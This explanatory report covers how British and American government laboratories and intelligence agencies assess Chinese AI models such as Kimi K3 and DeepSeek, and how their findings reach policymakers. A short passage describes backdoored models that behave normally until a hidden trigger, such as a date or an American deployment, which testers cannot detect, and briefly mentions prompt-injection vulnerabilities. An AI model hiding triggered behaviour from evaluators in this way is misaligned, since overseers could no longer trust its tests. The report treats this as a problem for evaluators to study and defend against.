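# Government bodies that assess foreign AI models and how their findings reach policymakers

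## Who assesses foreign AI and how findings should reach decision makers

Governments learn about rival countries' AI by testing the models they can get and collecting intelligence on the rest. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Seven days later two government laboratories, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the model's hacking ability well below that of the best American systems. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news item *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), by 25 July US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had cited the result and presidential adviser David Sacks was using it to argue that the panic over Kimi should end.

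The British laboratory is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research arm of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Neither laboratory is an intelligence agency, and governments want to know many things about a rival's AI that the laboratories' tests cannot measure.

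### What a tester can see

A model like Kimi K3 is a very large file of numbers set by training. If the developer publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone with enough hardware can download it and run it without the developer's help. This is close to ideal for a government tester, who can repeat a test as often as the budget allows, retrain the model to remove its refusals, study its inner workings and keep the copy permanently. A former State Department official points out in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that no data flows back to China.

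The developer of a *closed* model keeps the model file and offers access through a website or a programming interface. Testers can still set the model tasks, but the developer can read those tasks, limit their number, change the model overnight or close the account. A government therefore has reason to hesitate before sending secret test questions to a company in Beijing.

Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model during the week of the joint test because Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them. The two laboratories ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out. Moonshot released the weights the following Monday, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

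The American models in the comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. A foreign developer is unlikely to do the same for an American testing centre, so a closed Chinese model would probably be tested with its safeguards on. Safeguards hardly mattered in the test of Kimi K3, because the model's own did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If a better-guarded model refused, the testers would have no way of knowing whether it could carry them out.

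Most tests of this kind are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that makes different models' results comparable. The main one in the Kimi K3 assessment was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to build a working attack for each flaw, and its score depends on how far it gets through a series of milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. By Shen's account, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Those leading models make up the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given date. An unchanged model can fall well behind the frontier within months as more capable models appear.

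Officials can easily forget that a benchmark measures one kind of ability. The day after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. That result does not contradict the government's. Arena's is more useful to a trade official worried about American software companies, while the government's is more useful to an official who defends power stations.

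Even testers who have a model's weights find only the problems they think to look for. Just Security reports that when the security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 prompts on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the model became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. An ordinary coding benchmark contains no such prompts, so it would miss this problem. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned more generally in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

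### What takes intelligence collection

Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer made it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, and that it built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which means training on that model's outputs. Benchmark scores provide no evidence about the chips. A close resemblance between the two models' answers might raise suspicion of distillation, but Anthropic's account records or a source inside Moonshot would be much better evidence.

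Testers also cannot assess models that a company has trained but not released, the systems that the Chinese army fields, the number of chips in Chinese data centres or the plans of the leadership in Beijing. Intelligence agencies investigate these using human sources, intercepted communications, satellite pictures and much open material, such as procurement notices and company filings. Each of these gives a partial view. A satellite picture shows how large a data centre is and how much cooling equipment it has, but not which chips are inside or what they are being used to train.

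Test results are also easier for readers to check than intelligence judgements. A test result comes with an error bar, and anyone with the same model and tasks can repeat the test. An intelligence judgement usually comes with a verbal level of confidence (low, moderate or high) and rests on sources that most readers are not allowed to see. Officials can therefore dismiss an unwelcome intelligence judgement more easily than an unwelcome test result.

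How much testing can contribute depends partly on choices made in China. The House Homeland Security Committee treats the free release of weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the next phase, charging money, has begun. If Chinese developers start keeping their best models closed, CAISI and UK AISI will learn less from testing, and governments will have to rely more on their intelligence agencies.

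A test of a country's best model also leaves out how widely the country uses the technology it has. Ding (2023), a political scientist, explained this to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* by distinguishing innovation from diffusion. Ding sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into these two groups and averaged each country's rank. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against an American 26.9. On these figures, an assessment that counts only breakthroughs would overrate China's capacity for long-term growth, much as such assessments once overrated the Soviet Union. Ding acknowledged that the argument applies less to military power.

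An earlier judgement repeated in that testimony, that Chinese language models trailed "years, not months" behind their rivals, now looks outdated. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar overall to an American model only six months older. The distinction still holds, and it now also applies to the use of Chinese models within the United States, which neither CAISI nor the intelligence agencies can easily measure. The House report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

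### The American bodies

*Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US intelligence agencies developed around methods of collection more than around subjects. The CIA was created in 1947 to coordinate operations abroad and evaluate intelligence for the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) followed in 1952 to handle codes and intercepted signals, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1961 to handle military matters. Congress added a Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of these bodies has sole responsibility for foreign AI, and each covers the part that its methods or legal powers allow.

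| Body | What it can see of foreign AI | Answers to | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Reporting from across the 18 intelligence agencies; it does little collection of its own | The president | A yearly unclassified threat assessment |
| National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI | The same reporting, which it turns into joint judgements | The Director of National Intelligence | Occasional declassified assessments |
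| CIA | Human sources abroad, open sources and other agencies' reporting; it has a mission centre for China | The Director of National Intelligence and the president | Almost nothing on current questions |
| NSA, with its AI Security Center (founded 2023) | Foreign communications and networks; threats to American AI systems | The secretary of defense, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence matters | Security guidance, but not its intelligence |
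| DIA | Foreign armed forces and their use of AI | The secretary of defense | Occasional reports on foreign militaries; its director's testimony |
| FBI | Espionage, theft of trade secrets and smuggling inside the United States | The attorney general | Advisories; evidence that comes out in prosecutions |
| Energy Department laboratories | What models know about nuclear and other weapons, which the laboratories can test on classified premises; supercomputing | The secretary of energy | Scientific papers, but not classified tests |
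| CAISI | Any model it can download or reach through a public service | The secretary of commerce, through NIST | Model evaluations, when the department allows it |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export licence applications, chip shipments, checks on buyers abroad | The secretary of commerce | Export rules and lists of restricted companies; seldom the full evidence |

On paper, the agencies involved work together. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the 2025 order that gave CAISI its present role. Under that order, CAISI is to lead unclassified evaluations of American and adversary AI systems, coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy, and work with BIS. Answering a question such as whether Kimi K3 owes its ability to smuggled chips requires nearly all of these agencies.

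The National Intelligence Council is the natural place to combine secret and open evidence. Its National Intelligence Officers are the government's most senior experts on a region or subject, and *Estimating the estimators* describes how they condense the views of many agencies into one text. The council still exists but had lost much of its strength by mid-2026. Tulsi Gabbard, who directed ODNI until June, claimed to have dismissed some 500 people, 30 per cent of its workforce. More cuts came under her acting successor, Bill Pulte, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the council. ODNI borrows many of its analysts from the CIA and other agencies, so a single order can send them back. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, see a decline in ODNI's analytic rigour and political neutrality as well as its size.

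Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August 2026, has begun to reverse course. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a New York Times account that says he wants the office to return to its traditional job of coordinating the agencies. He also scrapped a plan to turn the office of the official who runs the president's daily briefing into a private dining room. In November, NBC News reported that Clayton was asking some dismissed staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials and do not establish how many people at the council now work on Chinese technology.

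In October 2026 the director, Clayton, also took charge of the White House's AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This makes the path from finding to decision about as short as it can be, since the person who receives the agencies' judgements on Chinese AI also leads the discussion of what to do about it. Intelligence services try to keep analysis apart from policy so that analysts have no stake in the answer, and Clayton's dual role weakens that safeguard by giving the analysts' chief a stake.

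### The routes a finding can take

The fastest classified route is the President's Daily Brief, a digest for the president and the few officials the president allows to read it. Its staff belongs to ODNI, as does the National Intelligence Council (ODNI, 2025). An analyst's urgent item can reach the president overnight, while an ordinary one takes some days to edit and check with other agencies. Items are short, which leaves little room for the caveats that come with a benchmark score. The director of national intelligence controls the briefings. The Washington Times (2026) reports that critics in both parties think this lets the director press analysts towards the conclusions the White House wants.

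A National Intelligence Estimate is slower and more thorough. A National Intelligence Officer oversees the drafting, the agencies argue over the wording, and those that disagree record their dissent. The finished text goes to the president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress. The process usually takes months and can take more than a year. In 2002 the agencies produced their estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, and its main conclusions were wrong.

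The ordinary pace is a serious handicap for assessing AI. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, on 8 July 2026. Eight days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better on the same cyber tests. An estimate on a six-month schedule can still be useful on chips, money and Beijing's plans, which change more slowly, but its account of the models will be out of date by the time it is published.

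Findings also enter policy through the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and security matters. Officials meet at several levels, from working groups up to cabinet members and finally the president, and meetings commonly open with an intelligence briefing. An issue can pass through every level in a day during a crisis, but a contested question of trade or technology can take months. The statute does not give the secretary of commerce a permanent seat on the council, so a CAISI result reaches it only if the president's staff invite the secretary or another agency presents the result.

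A department can also act directly, using its own powers. Commerce can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. Z.ai is already on the list under its former name, Zhipu. An interagency committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, though preparing the case beforehand takes longer. Commerce can also bar foreign technology from the American market. Just Security proposes the department's rule on Chinese connected cars as one precedent for AI models. Commerce first asked for comments on that rule in March 2024 and issued the final version in January 2025.

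The Treasury can impose sanctions, and it can threaten them without waiting for a test. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) appeared on 21 July, two days before the Kimi K3 assessment. The threat concerned distillation, and the assessment had no bearing on that issue.

Congress receives findings through closed briefings, which its committees can often get within days, and through public testimony, which depends on the hearing schedule. By law, the agencies must keep the two intelligence committees informed. Members also raise concerns by letter. On 29 July 2026, Cotton (2026), chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), demanded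 answers about unpublished CAISI findings by 1 September. The House report of November has a classified annex, so at least some of the people who wrote it received classified material. Turning findings into law takes months at best and often years.

Companies get advisories, mostly from the FBI, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. These tell the people who run networks and buy software about a threat and how to counter it. An advisory can come out within days of an attack, but guidance that several agencies and allied governments must all sign takes months.

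The last route is the public report, which people without a security clearance can read, including allied governments, companies deciding whether to build on a Chinese model, and Moonshot itself. How soon it appears depends less on the testing than on permission to publish. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the month of its release, finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after its release, and published on Kimi K3 within a week. According to the former State Department official writing in Just Security, CAISI also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This account is precise, but it is one insider's recollection. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*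 (Hsiao, 2026) says that in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

When a report is made public, a politician's interpretation may accompany it. When NIST announced CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, it included Lutnick's comment that the report made clear "American AI dominates". A busy reader may read the comment and skip the measurements.

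### Assessment, warning, decision, and how findings stall

An *assessment* is a judgement about what is the case. One example is the finding that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and so can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has initial access. A *warning* tells a particular person that harm is coming, early enough for that person to act. The same finding becomes a warning if somebody tells the official in charge of hospital networks that anyone will be able to download such a model from 27 July. A *decision* is a choice by someone with the authority to make it, including a considered choice to leave things as they are. Sacks and Khanna both used the Kimi K3 assessment. Sacks concluded from it that light regulation was working, while Khanna's letter cited its finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent attempts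 at hacking.

A finding can fail to affect policy at four points: nobody runs the test, the people who have the results do not pass them on, the recipient does not believe them, or the recipient believes them but does not act. More testing fixes only the first problem. The July assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so when it was published there was no public government finding on the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The DeepSeek-R1 results existed but did not leave the department.

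Disbelief is harder to document. The clearest recent case is not about AI, but it involves the National Intelligence Council, which works in the same building as analysts who write about Chinese AI. In April 2025 the council concluded that the Venezuelan government was not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, a finding that undercut the White House's legal reasoning. Gabbard later dismissed the council's acting chair, according to The Washington Times.

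The House Homeland Security Committee cites the response to the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE as an example of failure to act. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to pay billions of dollars to have it removed. Outsiders often can't tell whether officials in such a case doubted the warning or merely found it inconvenient, because officials seldom have to explain why they didn't act.

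## How governments came to test Chinese models, 2023 to July 2025

Britain and the United States announced their AI testing laboratories within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023. Officials were worried about the leading AI companies, most of them American, whose models were improving faster than governments could study them. Neither government set up its laboratory to watch China. CAISI, the American laboratory, formally took on Chinese models only in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised officials in Washington.

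### Laboratories for domestic models

Prime minister Rishi Sunak announced UK AISI on 26 October 2023. A week later, technology secretary Michelle Donelan described it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) as a more permanent form of an existing government taskforce. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In its foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", in which people were startled by their own invention.

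The institute's early tests were to examine whether models could help criminals and weapon makers, how they affected society, how easily their safeguards failed, and whether they might escape human control. The founders also decided it would consider open-source systems, which later made it easy to add Chinese models. They gave UK AISI no power over companies. It would not regulate, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would share what it learned with ministers, companies and other governments, and the founders hoped it would serve as an early warning system.

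The Department of Commerce (2023) announced CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Its first tasks were to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), CAISI launched in February 2024. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

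OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the government early access to their models because they expected to gain technical advice or a better reputation. Chinese companies had no such incentive, so CAISI's original method of getting early access would not work for their models. CAISI would have to wait until those models were released.

### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) required CAISI to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and if the developers agreed. The tests were to assess whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities. CAISI also had to develop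 or recommend benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Biden assigned the classified testing to other agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could accelerate cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to start building equivalent tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Any agency that tested a model had to send CAISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. CAISI, a small office in a standards agency, had to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser.

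The public orders to the intelligence agencies were about protecting American AI. ODNI and the National Security Council's staff had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities so that the agencies could better spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI. ODNI also had to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly disrupt. Neither order required an estimate of how good Chinese AI was. The closest thing to such an estimate was an economic study of the advantages that American AI companies held over their competitors, which Biden assigned to an economic adviser.

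The public text neither requires nor forbids testing Chinese models. Biden's definition of a frontier model covers any general-purpose system near the leading edge, whoever made it, and the orders to the Energy Department expressly included moving open-weight models into its test facilities. A classified annex dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI, so it may have contained an order to test Chinese models.

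None of these orders is still in force. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but he left the memorandum in place until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, rescinded it and its associated guidance. Agencies may keep any test equipment they built, because the rescission did not remove their legal authority. But they no longer have to send results to CAISI within 30 days, and the yearly report to the president is no longer required.

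In the replacement, which is blunter about foreign AI, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology, from chips and data to applications and government policy, where it threatens American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state is to work out how to share the findings with allies. CAISI does not appear in the public text, and Trump did not address the document to the secretary of commerce.

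### DeepSeek and the question of warning

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model four months earlier with a preview of o1. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for o1, and answered 71.5 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 75.7 per cent for o1. Anyone could download R1's weights, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI later told congressional investigators that DeepSeek was the first company to match its reasoning models, ahead of OpenAI's American rivals.

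Before R1, DeepSeek had released V2 in May 2024, a model so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese companies. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model and reported results close to those of OpenAI's preview. On 26 December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about 5.6 million dollars. That figure left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips, and many newspapers later missed this.

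The markets paid little attention to DeepSeek's models until 27 January, a week after R1 came out and a month after V3. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train on, then briefly lost about 600 billion dollars of its value, as the host recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition*. Investors had suddenly begun to doubt that leading models needed so many of its best chips. The change by then was mostly that more people had noticed DeepSeek. Its free app had climbed to the top of the download charts, and people who would never open a technical report could try the model on their phones.

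On 28 January, Meyer (2025) judged in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's rise had surprised the administration much as it had surprised investors. The officials had been in their jobs for eight days. Meyer's judgement is a journalist's reading of their public behaviour and doesn't show what their briefing papers contained.

The documented warnings from before January 2025 were DeepSeek's own publications, which were specific and open to anybody, and the American government's public warnings, which were general. Biden's memorandum said that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more than American developers could match. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Neither would have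 led an official to expect a Chinese reasoning model in January.

No intelligence agency has published a warning about DeepSeek from before the release of R1. One may exist, since items in the President's Daily Brief normally stay secret for decades. Outsiders therefore can't say whether the agencies missed DeepSeek or gave a warning that nobody read. A miss is at least plausible, because the review of intelligence priorities that Biden ordered wasn't due until 22 January, two days after R1 appeared. The review's stated subject was threats to American AI.

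Much of what people have said since is hindsight. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China commission, said of Chinese developers "I think they're doing better than we think they are", according to The Washington Times (2025). The remark was a reaction to DeepSeek, so it is not evidence that anyone foresaw it. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also spoke after the event, but made a claim that others can check. Fist told the House Science Committee that Washington was caught off guard even though DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. The public evidence supports this. The problem was less a lack of information than the lack of someone whose job was to read it, judge it and tell a decision maker.

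If the insider account in Just Security is accurate, CAISI ran a quick test of R1 when its staff were under no public order to test Chinese models. The results stayed in the Commerce Department, so the first people who investigated DeepSeek publicly could not use them.

### Congress asks for a different institute

The House Select Committee on the CCP is a bipartisan committee on competition with China. Its *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) introduced the report "DeepSeek Unmasked" on 16 April 2025. The report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, slanting its answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models and using restricted American chips.

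The evidence for the accusations varies in strength. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that it stores users' data in China. The committee cited security researchers who had found links in the login page to China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, but conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through those links. This evidence concerns DeepSeek's app and website, not copies of R1 that people run on their own machines.

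The committee repeated private testers' finding that the chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on 85 per cent of politically sensitive topics. It called distillation "highly likely", relying on OpenAI and other American companies, which can see suspicious accounts on their own systems but also compete with DeepSeek. It also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export rules and could sell it to China without a licence until that same month.

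Three months after R1's release, a congressional committee relied on start-ups, newspapers and DeepSeek's rivals to judge how dangerous the model was. The committee complained of a "piecemeal approach" to preventing strategic surprise. It recommended that Commerce and other departments monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI, including the researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks most important to that progress.

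On 23 May the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked Lutnick to give much of this work to CAISI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), they wanted CAISI to assess the security-related capabilities and the vulnerabilities of the most advanced PRC models, and to benchmark those models against American ones. They also wanted it to help companies prevent theft and to prepare strategies for different ways the competition might develop. They chose CAISI because it already had technical staff, testing experience and good relations with the industry.

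The two lawmakers spoke of "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" Chinese progress. CAISI was well placed to understand it. Prediction is harder for a testing laboratory. Testing successive releases can show how fast a company has been improving, but the next release depends on how many chips the company can get, whom it hires and what Beijing wants from it. To learn these things, CAISI would need reporting from BIS and the intelligence agencies, and the published summary of the letter doesn't mention how CAISI would get any.

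### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI got its new name within weeks, in a reorganisation by Lutnick that the House Science Committee (2026) dates to June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that these would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI remained part of NIST and the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would still run unclassified tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick called these "demonstrable risks", a phrase that fits harms a tester can show today better than harms that future models might cause. His examples left out two of the dangers on Biden's list, models that act maliciously on their own and models that automate the building of others. They also left out discrimination, privacy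 and the other civil rights subjects that Biden had asked the testers to address where appropriate. Biden's memorandum was still formally in force, so for a year CAISI had two sets of instructions that did not match.

The new duties on foreign AI went further than Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked. Besides comparing American and adversary systems, CAISI was to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It was also to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a developer builds in on purpose. Fist's testimony shows why backdoors are hard to find. Researchers at Anthropic had trained models to behave normally until a chosen condition was met, and Fist warned that the condition could be a date or a sign that the model was running inside an American organisation. A tester who doesn't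 know the condition can run thousands of ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong.

The public record doesn't establish that Lutnick's statement was a response to the letter, although it came soon after and overlaps heavily with it. A reorganisation of this kind usually takes more than a few days to prepare, so it may already have been under way when the lawmakers wrote.

Lutnick also directed CAISI to represent American interests abroad, guard against foreign regulation that it considered burdensome, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties give CAISI an interest in finding that American models are better when it tests them. Its measurements may be sound, but a government such as Indonesia's or Brazil's has a reason to discount them when choosing between American and Chinese models.

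### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, turned Lutnick's list into presidential policy. The plan has no legal force of its own. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, Charlie Bullock observed the same day in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed.

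The table compares the tasks in the four documents that shaped CAISI's role.

| Task | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lawmakers' letter, May 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing American frontier models for security risks | Yes, voluntarily and before release | Not among the requests | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Yes |
| Capabilities of Chinese models | No public order | Yes | Yes, as "adversary" systems | Yes |
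| Adoption of foreign AI | No | Not among the requests | Yes | Yes |
| State of the competition | Economic study of American advantages, by another office | Yes, through benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerabilities in foreign AI | No public order | Yes | Yes, including backdoors | Yes |
| Foreign influence through AI | No public order | Not among the requests | Yes | Yes |
| Where the findings go | Yearly report to the president | Not specified | Not specified | Publication, for PRC frontier models |

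CAISI compares the capabilities of American and Chinese models by scoring them on the same tasks. The results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they try to get the best performance from each model.

*Adoption* means how many people and companies use foreign models, and what they use them for. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first evaluation CAISI published under the plan, used downloads from model-sharing websites as one measure. Downloads are easy to count, but the totals are hard to interpret. A student who tries a model once and a bank that builds its customer service on it may each account for one download, and people can copy a model between machines without adding to the count.

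The *state of international competition* is the broadest item and the hardest for a testing laboratory to assess alone. CAISI can compare released models but depends on other agencies for nearly everything else, which is presumably why the White House told it to work with national security agencies on these tasks.

*Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that someone else can exploit, such as a model's readiness to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Testers can measure them by staging the attack many times and counting how often it works. Backdoors are also vulnerabilities, with the difficulty that Fist described. According to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the Action Plan also treats the use of foreign AI in critical infrastructure as part of the problem, so the same flaw could matter much more in some places than in others.

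*Malign foreign influence* covers the possibility that a model spreads a government's propaganda or hides what that government wants hidden. Chinese law requires AI services to reflect "core socialist values", which is a good reason to test for this. Evaluators usually ask the model politically sensitive questions and grade its answers. The results depend heavily on the graders, who must decide which statements are false, which are slanted and which are merely views that Beijing happens to share.

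The instruction to publish was new. NIST describes it as an order to research and publish evaluations of frontier PRC models, but the plan's wording is narrower. It tells CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of whether these models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The plan's other tasks include no commitment to publish. Officials could therefore publish a broad comparison or withhold it.

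The Action Plan also changed who would hear from CAISI first. Biden's memorandum guaranteed a report only to the president, covering what CAISI had learned about frontier models generally. The plan named the public as an audience for findings about Chinese models in particular. This benefited Congress, foreign governments and companies, and gave the commerce secretary a reason to care how each result would look in the news.

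### The dispute over the new direction

Supporters of the change mainly criticized it for coming so late. Fist compared DeepSeek to Huawei's 2023 release of a smartphone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which had also surprised Washington, and argued that the country could not let this happen again. One American AI executive told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the American lead, which some in the industry put at 18 months, was closer to three months. If that was roughly right, the government had been planning on a larger lead than it had, and regular tests would have shown this earlier. In a June letter to Lutnick, which the committee published, Moolenaar cited R1 as a sign of how quickly China was advancing and asked for a policy to stop China from taking over the global AI ecosystem.

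Kuiken argued for going further and assuming "at all times" that China's best work was "behind the curtain". This is prudent advice for a military planner but a poor guide for a testing laboratory, because no test of a released model could provide evidence against it. It also fits R1 badly, since DeepSeek had put its best model and much of the method on the internet.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, gave a different view to the same House committee as Fist. Her testimony compared how open DeepSeek and other leading developers were about their research, data and testing, and argued for open academic research. According to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*, she told members that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better".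 The university's summary warned that the AI race might undermine ethical development.

The more specific fear was that ranking Chinese models would take up time CAISI had meant to spend checking American ones. CAISI was small, and Lutnick had just taken the word "safety" out of its name. Supporters could reply that the two jobs use mostly the same tools. To measure how far a Chinese model lags, CAISI has to test an American model on the same tasks, and a good test of hacking ability works on both.

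That reply is right about the equipment, but it leaves out how officials use the results. Suppose an American model is twice as good as a Chinese one at breaking into computer networks. An official tracking the competition will take this as good news, while one worried about what the American model might do in the wrong hands, or on its own, will take it as a warning. CAISI's staff could serve both officials with one set of tests, but only if somebody asked them about the risks, and after June 2025 their political superiors were mostly asking about the competition.

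Some people who worried about dangerous AI were disappointed, but Bullock was "particularly excited" that the Action Plan provided for government evaluations of frontier models and accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. UK AISI had made a similar change of name in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", but its purpose changed less. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the minister still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

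## The first published evaluations: DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025

On 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the Action Plan gave it the job, CAISI published a 69-page evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of how DeepSeek compared with the leading American models. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evidence is strongest on security and weakest on cost. In December, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

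### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

The DeepSeek models were R1 (the reasoning model from January 2025), R1-0528 (its May update) and V3.1 (released in August). CAISI compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI (GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). V3.1 was about six weeks old when the evaluation appeared, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that DeepSeek had released a successor that same week.

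Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the other six covered subjects such as security and censorship. Many of the benchmarks were public tests that any laboratory can run. CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

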